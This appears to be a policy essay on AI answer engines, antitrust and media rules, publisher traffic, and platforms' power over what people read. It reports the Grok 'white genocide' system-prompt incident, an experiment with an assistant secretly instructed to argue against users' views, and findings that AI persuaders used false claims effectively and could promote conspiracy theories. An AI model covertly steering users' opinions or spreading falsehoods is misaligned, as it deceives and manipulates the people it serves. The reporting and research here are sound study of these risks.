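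An AI Overview answers a query from pages Google has crawled on the open web, so it looks much more like part of the search engine. Google could weaken that defence by paying for content, because overviews written mostly from licensed articles would more closely resemble the sports panel. Complainants would still need to find similar services in Google's results, where ChatGPT's answers don't normally appear.

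British rules apply more directly to AI answers. In June 2026 the CMA also imposed requirements on fair ranking and data portability. The fair-ranking rule, as the CMA proposed it in January, would require Google to show that it ranks results fairly, including in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and to give businesses an effective way to complain. A publisher could use this rule to challenge how Google selects sources, but not Google's decision to write an answer.

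The portability rule lets people take their own Google search data to another service. An assistant that received someone's search history with their consent could see the sequence of searches that the EU's filter hides. But it would learn only about people who took the trouble to transfer their data, and perhaps few will.

### Access to phones and messaging apps

Around 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone. On these phones, Google's Gemini can respond to a spoken command, read the screen and carry out tasks in other apps, while assistants that users install themselves mostly can't. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* on AI services, a companion to the document on search data, lists 11 Android features that Google must open to rivals free of charge. Most must be available by 1 August 2027, but Google has another year to let several assistants each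 listen for their own spoken command.

Someone could then ask ChatGPT aloud to find the ward's closing date and add it to a calendar, without opening an app. This removes one of Gemini's advantages, even if Gemini remains the default. But Google may restrict five of the most sensitive features, including control of other apps, to certified assistants. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that certification returns some control to Google. Outright obstruction would be fairly easy to spot, because independent certifiers will take part and each decision is due within four weeks. Strict standards that only large firms can afford to meet would be harder to challenge.

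WhatsApp raises a similar problem for Meta. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses so that, from 15 January 2026, other companies could no longer offer general-purpose AI assistants through the app, while Meta AI remained available. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December to suspend the change, and the European Commission opened a separate case under the EU's rules on abuse of dominance. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it planned to order temporary access for rivals. Meta responded in March by offering them access in Europe for a year for a fee.

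The offer reopened WhatsApp without a ruling that Meta had broken the law, but a fee can shut rivals out almost as effectively as a ban. If Meta charged 5 cents per reply, an assistant that sent someone 200 replies a month would owe €10, probably more than it could earn from a free user. Meta AI would pay nothing to an outside company. A useful order would therefore need to require access and control its price, as the Android decision does by setting the price at zero.

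### Can ChatGPT become a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act?

So far these orders treat OpenAI as a challenger. The Digital Markets Act could also apply to ChatGPT itself. The law has no separate category for AI assistants, so the Commission would have to treat ChatGPT as one of the services already listed, most plausibly an online search engine or a virtual assistant. The Commission has taken a step towards treating it as a search engine by letting chatbots receive data that the law reserves for search engines. ChatGPT's designation in August under the Digital Services Act doesn't impose any duties under the Digital Markets Act.

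The law presumes that a firm is a gatekeeper if it is large enough and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A market value of €75 billion meets the size test, and OpenAI is worth far more. But the service must have had that many users in each of the last three financial years. ChatGPT added web search only in late 2024, so as a search engine it is unlikely to qualify automatically before the end of 2027. The Commission could designate it earlier after a market investigation.

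Designation would require OpenAI to share its search data with rivals and bar it from favouring its own services in rankings. If the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, OpenAI would also have to offer businesses access on fair and non-discriminatory terms. Publishers could rely on that duty, though it doesn't clearly entitle them to payment.

### Would more AI platforms help publishers?

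The European Commission expects stronger search alternatives to give businesses more sources of traffic. The main objection is that new AI platforms may answer questions themselves and send publishers even fewer visitors than Google does.

The rates that Shi and colleagues found for visits to outside websites, 31.1% for Google queries and 5.4% for ChatGPT sessions, give a rough idea of the possible loss. Treating a session as one question, suppose people ask 1,000 questions and 200 of them move from Google to a chatbot:

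- visits before: 1,000 × 0.311 = 311
- visits after: 800 × 0.311 + 200 × 0.054 ≈ 260

Websites would lose about 16% of their visits even though the market for answers had become more competitive. The loss would be smaller if those 200 people would otherwise have used AI Mode. The same orders also help conventional search engines, and the loss would nearly disappear if the 200 people moved to one of those instead.

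Publishers could instead gain a better bargaining position, since a newcomer whose crawler they can safely block may have to pay. The American judgment leaves publishers' power to block in place, because it gives rivals the addresses of web pages but no rights over the content. Websites lose about 0.26 visits for each question that moves, or 1.3p if a visit is worth 5p. A licence would have to pay at least that much per question to make up for the loss. The tenth of a cent per answer in the earlier example of compulsory payment would cover less than a tenth of it.

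Several platforms bidding for exclusive material might pay more than 1.3p, but they could replace most other reports as easily as Google can. The objection therefore largely holds for most news publishers, at least while chatbots send so few visitors. It is a weaker reason to protect Google's lead, because publishers are already losing visits to AI Overviews and have few other large sources of traffic. Orders that open the market would help publishers more if every large AI platform, including new ones, also had to pay for the reporting it used.

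## Power over what people read, and the rules that address it

Even if many AI platforms competed and all of them paid for reporting, each company would control what its users learned about the hospital ward. Suppose the health authority blames the closure on a shortage of nurses, while a union blames budget cuts. When the resident asks why the ward is closing, the platform's software picks a few reports and merges them into one account. That account can give both explanations, leave one out, or present one as fact and the other as an accusation. The company also decides which sources the answer credits and which questions the assistant refuses.

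### Newspaper owners, ranked links and single answers

A newspaper owner can slant coverage too, but everyone who buys the paper gets the same front page, so rivals can point out what it omits. The owner also depends on editors and reporters, who may refuse an order or leak it.

A search engine influences readers through the order of its links, and it can push a report onto the second page of results, which few people open. But the list still names several outlets, and readers can pick one they trust or compare two. A generated answer hides much of this, so someone who distrusts a tabloid may not notice that the answer relies on it. Friedmann (2026), in *Great Disappearance Acts*, also warns that language models present wrong answers with "the same aplomb" as right ones.

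An AI company can also change its answers for everyone at once, for example by editing the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before each conversation. Each person sees only their own answers, so a change can be hard to spot. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. People noticed quickly because the claims were out of place. The change would have been harder to notice if Grok had stopped mentioning one side of a dispute.

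### Which sources Google's overviews use

Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 trending US searches on Google over 40 days in March and April 2026 for *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of them. That is far below the 41% in Agarwal and Sen's browser experiment, probably in part because half of the trending searches were about sport and few were questions. Google showed an overview for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest.

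The rate also varied by subject. It was 7.5% for politics and 9.6% for law and government, but 26.6% for health. Google says it is cautious about sensitive topics but doesn't publish its criteria, so outsiders can't tell why it answers one political question and not another.

The typical overview cited eight pages. Nearly 30% of cited sites did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search, so a publisher can't infer from its ranking whether an overview will use its work. Citations in overviews were spread more widely than links in ordinary results. The 100 most-cited sites received 57% of citations, while the 100 most common sites in ordinary results had 72% of links.

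The sources cited in the overviews were more credible on average than the full first page of search results, but slightly less credible than the top three results. People who normally read one of the first links therefore don't get more credible sources from an overview. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, based on expert and public ratings of news sites, the cited sites averaged 0.73 and all first-page results 0.61. Much of that gap comes from social media and video sites, which made up half of the first-page links but only 14% of citations. Aral and colleagues had earlier found that overviews cited less credible sources than ordinary search, using broader categories of credibility.

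### How accurate the answers are

The researchers then used a language model to divide the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and check each one against the cited pages:

- supported by a cited page: 89.0%
- not mentioned in any cited page: 7.0%
- contradicted by a cited page: 2.7%
- cited pages disagreed with each other: 1.4%

Human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked. But an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. The researchers also could not collect the text of cited social media posts and videos. If those sources supported every claim they might have, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

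An overview contains about 13 claims on average, so at 11% it would have:

13 × 0.11 ≈ 1.4 unsupported claims

The errors were concentrated in some overviews, and 42% of overviews had none. In political overviews, about 6% of claims were unsupported, a lower share than average. But this method can't detect what an overview leaves out. If an answer about the ward mentioned only the shortage of nurses, every sentence could pass the check even though the union's explanation was missing.

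In 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters, coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, judged whole answers from four AI assistants to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sourcing. This is higher than the error rate in the overview study, but the two rates aren't comparable because the journalists applied a stricter standard and tested models that are now more than a year old.

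### How many people get news from AI

Few people relied on chatbots for news in 2025. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for that year, which covers 48 countries and territories, found that 7% of people, and 15% of those under 25, had used one for news in the past week. In August 2025, Pew Research Center found that 9% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, while three quarters never did. The numbers have probably risen since, because many more people now use chatbots.

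These surveys also miss much of people's exposure to AI-written text. People who see an overview while searching Google haven't chosen to get news from a chatbot and may not realise that a machine wrote it. Google reported in July 2025 that overviews had more than 2 billion users.

Politics is a small part of what people discuss with assistants. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, 5.75% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only 0.51% concerned elections or voting, though the midterms were a few weeks away.

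### Persuasion in an open conversation

An owner might also want an assistant to argue for a position. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well AI does this against people with strong reasons to win. Britons rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, then discussed it in writing with either an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The debaters included four world champions, and the best performers could win up to £1,000. The effects below are in points, compared with a chat about a non-political subject:

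| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI also did better at raising money. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with AI increased the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

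The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did only as well as debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and people were poor at telling which persuaders had made things up.

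In conversations that the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so an owner who wanted to affect an election would need to reach people shortly before they voted.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies supplying AI models could also influence a contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access. Persuasiveness also varies by model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that the seven models they tested, taken together, outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

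Developers can use the same control to protect the public. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found, in experiments with nearly 4,000 Americans, that models could increase belief in conspiracy theories as well as reduce it. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to try. Users benefit from such limits but depend on the company to keep them.

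### Covert persuasion in everyday use

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a particular issue. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a company tries to persuade people who came for help with something else. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then assigned 3,160 of them at random to one of three groups for eight weeks:

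- an assistant with secret instructions to argue against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally
- an ordinary assistant
- an ordinary assistant, followed by one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the person's view

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.49. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero (95% range −1.6 to 3.7).

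One reason for the small effect is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. But even on people who did receive an argument, the estimated effect was only 0.09 points, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a full discussion.

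People given the covert arguments rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they didn't use it any less during the experiment.

### What an owner could gain

A small average effect can still matter if an assistant has many users. Among 10 million voters, 1 percentage point is 100,000 people, though the estimate ranges from 370,000 people moved in the intended direction to 160,000 moved the other way. Views on basic income are also relatively easy to change, because most Americans have no firm opinion on it. Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect in a prominent election, where more people have already made up their minds.

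An owner could instead have the assistant argue openly with anyone who brings up an issue. If 5% of users did so and each moved as much as people in the experiment, the effect on all users would be:

0.05 × 21 ≈ 1 percentage point

This is about the same as the covert campaign achieved, but it would be much easier to notice. It may also be an overestimate, because people who raise politics themselves tend to have firmer views.

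Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that the persuasive ability AI shows in experiments may be hard to turn into meaningful influence in real life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI persuasion is working outside studies, although every campaign and intelligence agency could use it. A successful covert effort might leave little evidence. But political campaigns have strong reasons to use anything that works as well as the experiments suggest, and some would probably talk about it.

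None of these experiments measured the effect of choosing sources or leaving out facts. An owner might protect a politician better with an assistant that never mentioned a scandal than with one that praised the politician. Users wouldn't need to start a political discussion or accept an argument for the omission to affect them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites an experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries shifted people's attitudes and support for policies, so ordinary answers can influence opinion. How much an owner could achieve this way over months is unknown.

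### Antitrust and the marketplace of ideas

The legal scholar Maurice Stucke argues that antitrust law should protect competition between viewpoints as well as competition on price. In *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas*, which expands on the INET essay discussed earlier, he points out that Google typically gives an AI model only the first ten search results. A viewpoint that Google ranks lower can therefore be missing from AI answers as well as from the results most people read.

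This argument is somewhat weaker for Google's own answers, since the overview study found that nearly a third of the sites they cited weren't on the first page of search results. Rival assistants that buy Google's results may depend more on its ranking.

Stucke doesn't expect competition alone to solve the problem, because platforms funded by advertising compete for attention, and divisive material attracts it. In one experiment, a browser extension hid toxic posts from some of the 742 participants on Facebook, X and YouTube for six weeks. Those participants spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day. A platform that hid toxic posts could therefore lose users to one that didn't. Stucke would first restrict advertising based on personal data and then use antitrust.

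Existing US antitrust law is also limited, because it doesn't prohibit a monopolist from making its news coverage worse. Stucke wants US states to pass laws modelled on two bills that failed in Congress. One would generally stop dominant platforms from favouring their own products. The other would stop Google from owning both the leading search engine and an AI model that relies on it.

The main objection is that a law against suppressing ideas lets officials decide which ideas a company has suppressed. In July 2025 the US Justice Department argued that antitrust law protects competition in "the marketplace of ideas". It filed the argument in a lawsuit that Children's Health Defense, a group that campaigns against vaccines, had brought against the *Washington Post* and other news organisations. Stucke cites the filing as a sign of growing agreement. But a newspaper that rejects claims about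 vaccines may just be exercising editorial judgement, and it now has to worry that prosecutors will call this a restraint of trade.

A 1945 case that Stucke also relies on suggests a way to limit the danger. The Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news agency owned by its member newspapers, because its rules let members keep out their competitors. The ruling gave rival papers a fairer chance to join without controlling what anyone printed. The same limit would allow orders to share search data or end exclusive contracts, which do not depend on the excluded firms' opinions, but not an order to show more conservative or more liberal sources.

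### Political pressure on a small number of platforms

A government that can put pressure on AI companies can influence their assistants' answers without a new law. It is hard to intimidate thousands of newspapers at once, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together have more than four fifths of assistant users, so pressure on the three companies that run them could affect most answers. Each company also needs things governments control, such as public contracts, permits for data centres and approval for mergers.

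Federal and state officials in the United States have already tried to influence what platforms show. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a report that some of their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on opposing antisemitism. Later that month, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Stucke notes that in February 2026 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission sent Apple a warning letter about reports that Apple News promoted left-wing outlets and suppressed conservative ones.

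Since 2023, China has required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese chatbots commonly refuse to discuss the killing of protesters near Tiananmen Square in 1989.

In the United States, the Constitution gives companies some protection from government pressure. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that officials may not coerce private firms into punishing speech the officials dislike. But a company has to be willing to sue the government to enforce that protection, and it may find it easier to make a small change to its model that no user will notice. This risk would remain even if none of the AI companies' owners had political aims.

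### Ownership limits and the European Media Freedom Act

Many countries limit how much of the media one owner can control. German law has long presumed that a television company has too much power over opinion once its channels reach 30% of the national audience in a year. Such a company can't buy more channels until its share falls.

These limits cover broadcasters and, in some countries, newspapers, but generally not AI platforms. A comparable limit for assistants would be difficult to apply because measures of their share differ widely. ChatGPT has 46% of users by one measure and 81% of use by another, and neither shows how much of that use is for news. It also isn't clear what a company above the limit should do, since it can't sell half of a model. One possible answer is to follow German television law, which requires the largest commercial channels to give some airtime to independent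 producers. A very large assistant might similarly have to offer news answers from an independent organisation.

The European Media Freedom Act, most of which took effect in August 2025, requires EU countries to assess how media mergers, including those involving online platforms, would affect pluralism and editorial independence. This rule could apply if an AI company bought a newspaper group, but not if the company won the group's readers by offering a better service.

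The act also requires very large online platforms to give recognised media outlets reasons and 24 hours to respond before restricting their content for breaking the platform's rules. This helps a newspaper whose posts Facebook plans to hide. The requirement doesn't cover search engines, and the EU has classified ChatGPT as one. Even if it did, a newspaper would have no decision to challenge when ChatGPT left its report out of an answer, because nothing would have been removed.

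### What the Digital Services Act requires of ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to regulating the answers themselves. The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Act in August, giving OpenAI until January 2027 to meet extra duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks to elections, fundamental rights and public security, among others. Google Search has had the same duties since 2023, and they extend to its AI features.

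The act names media pluralism as an area of risk. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), OpenAI's risk assessment should therefore consider how ChatGPT selects and cites sources, and how this affects publishers' visibility. OpenAI must also submit to independent audits, publish a register of the advertisements it shows and give approved researchers access to data. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right of access to study whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by reducing visits to news sites.

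The duties may not cover everything ChatGPT does. The designation is based on its search function, but ChatGPT often answers without searching the web. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. If it doesn't, the rules could cover an answer about a politician only when ChatGPT searches the web for it.

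The act also leaves companies to assess their own risks and propose their own measures. No rule sets a minimum number of sources or defines when an answer is too one-sided. This discretion protects companies from officials who might want to dictate answers, but it makes a weak assessment hard to challenge. Chatbots too small for designation are not subject to these duties.

### Disclosure and outside audits

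Companies could tell the public more by reporting how often their assistants answer or refuse questions on each political subject, which outlets the assistants cite most, and when the relevant instructions changed. After the incident in May 2025, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts. Britain's rules on fair ranking and attribution cover Google's search features but not ChatGPT or Claude.

Publishing a system prompt reveals only part of what shapes an answer, because training can change the views a model expresses without changing its instructions. Publishing full details of how a platform selects sources would also help companies and campaigns get their own pages into answers. Simple labels identifying text as AI-generated seem to do little for readers. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment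 with more than 1,500 Americans in which a message about public policy was just as persuasive when labeled as AI-generated, even though most people believed the label.

Audits don't depend on readers' vigilance. An outside group can send the same questions to an assistant every week and compare the answers. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors can find it. Their assistant mentioned basic income in 3.4% of conversations. If an auditor held 100 similar conversations, the chance of at least one mention would be:

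1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

The auditor would still need to know how often an unmodified assistant raises the subject. Auditors will find omissions harder to detect, because they have to know what an answer should have included. Assistants that remember their users are harder still to check, since a test account may not get the answers a real person would.

Anyone can run such tests on a small scale, but frequent checks take a lot of work without the company's cooperation. The overview study needed considerable engineering to collect 40 days of data on one product in one country. The study calls for Google to give auditors direct technical access. In the EU, the Digital Services Act guarantees some access to the largest services. Elsewhere, researchers mostly depend on what companies allow.

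### Public-service and publicly funded AI

Governments could also pay for an alternative, as many do with public broadcasting. In September 2025, Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model. They published its parameters, training data and methods, and respected websites' requests not to use their content. The EU has funded an open index of the web, which could let new assistants find news without relying on Google or Microsoft.

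Anyone can use these projects, and other developers can build on them. But they are far smaller than the leading platforms, and neither is a news service that most people would think to open. A public broadcaster might do better by offering an assistant that answers from its own journalism. People could use it to check a commercial assistant's answer about the hospital ward. However, it would influence only those who used it, and it might take visits from local newspapers, as commercial assistants do.

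Public funding gives politicians another way to apply pressure. A government that pays for a popular assistant could threaten its budget over an unwelcome answer, as governments have threatened broadcasters over unwelcome reports. Long-term funding and an independent board would make this harder. A second, separately funded assistant would also help, because a government that pressured one would still have to explain why the other gave a different answer.
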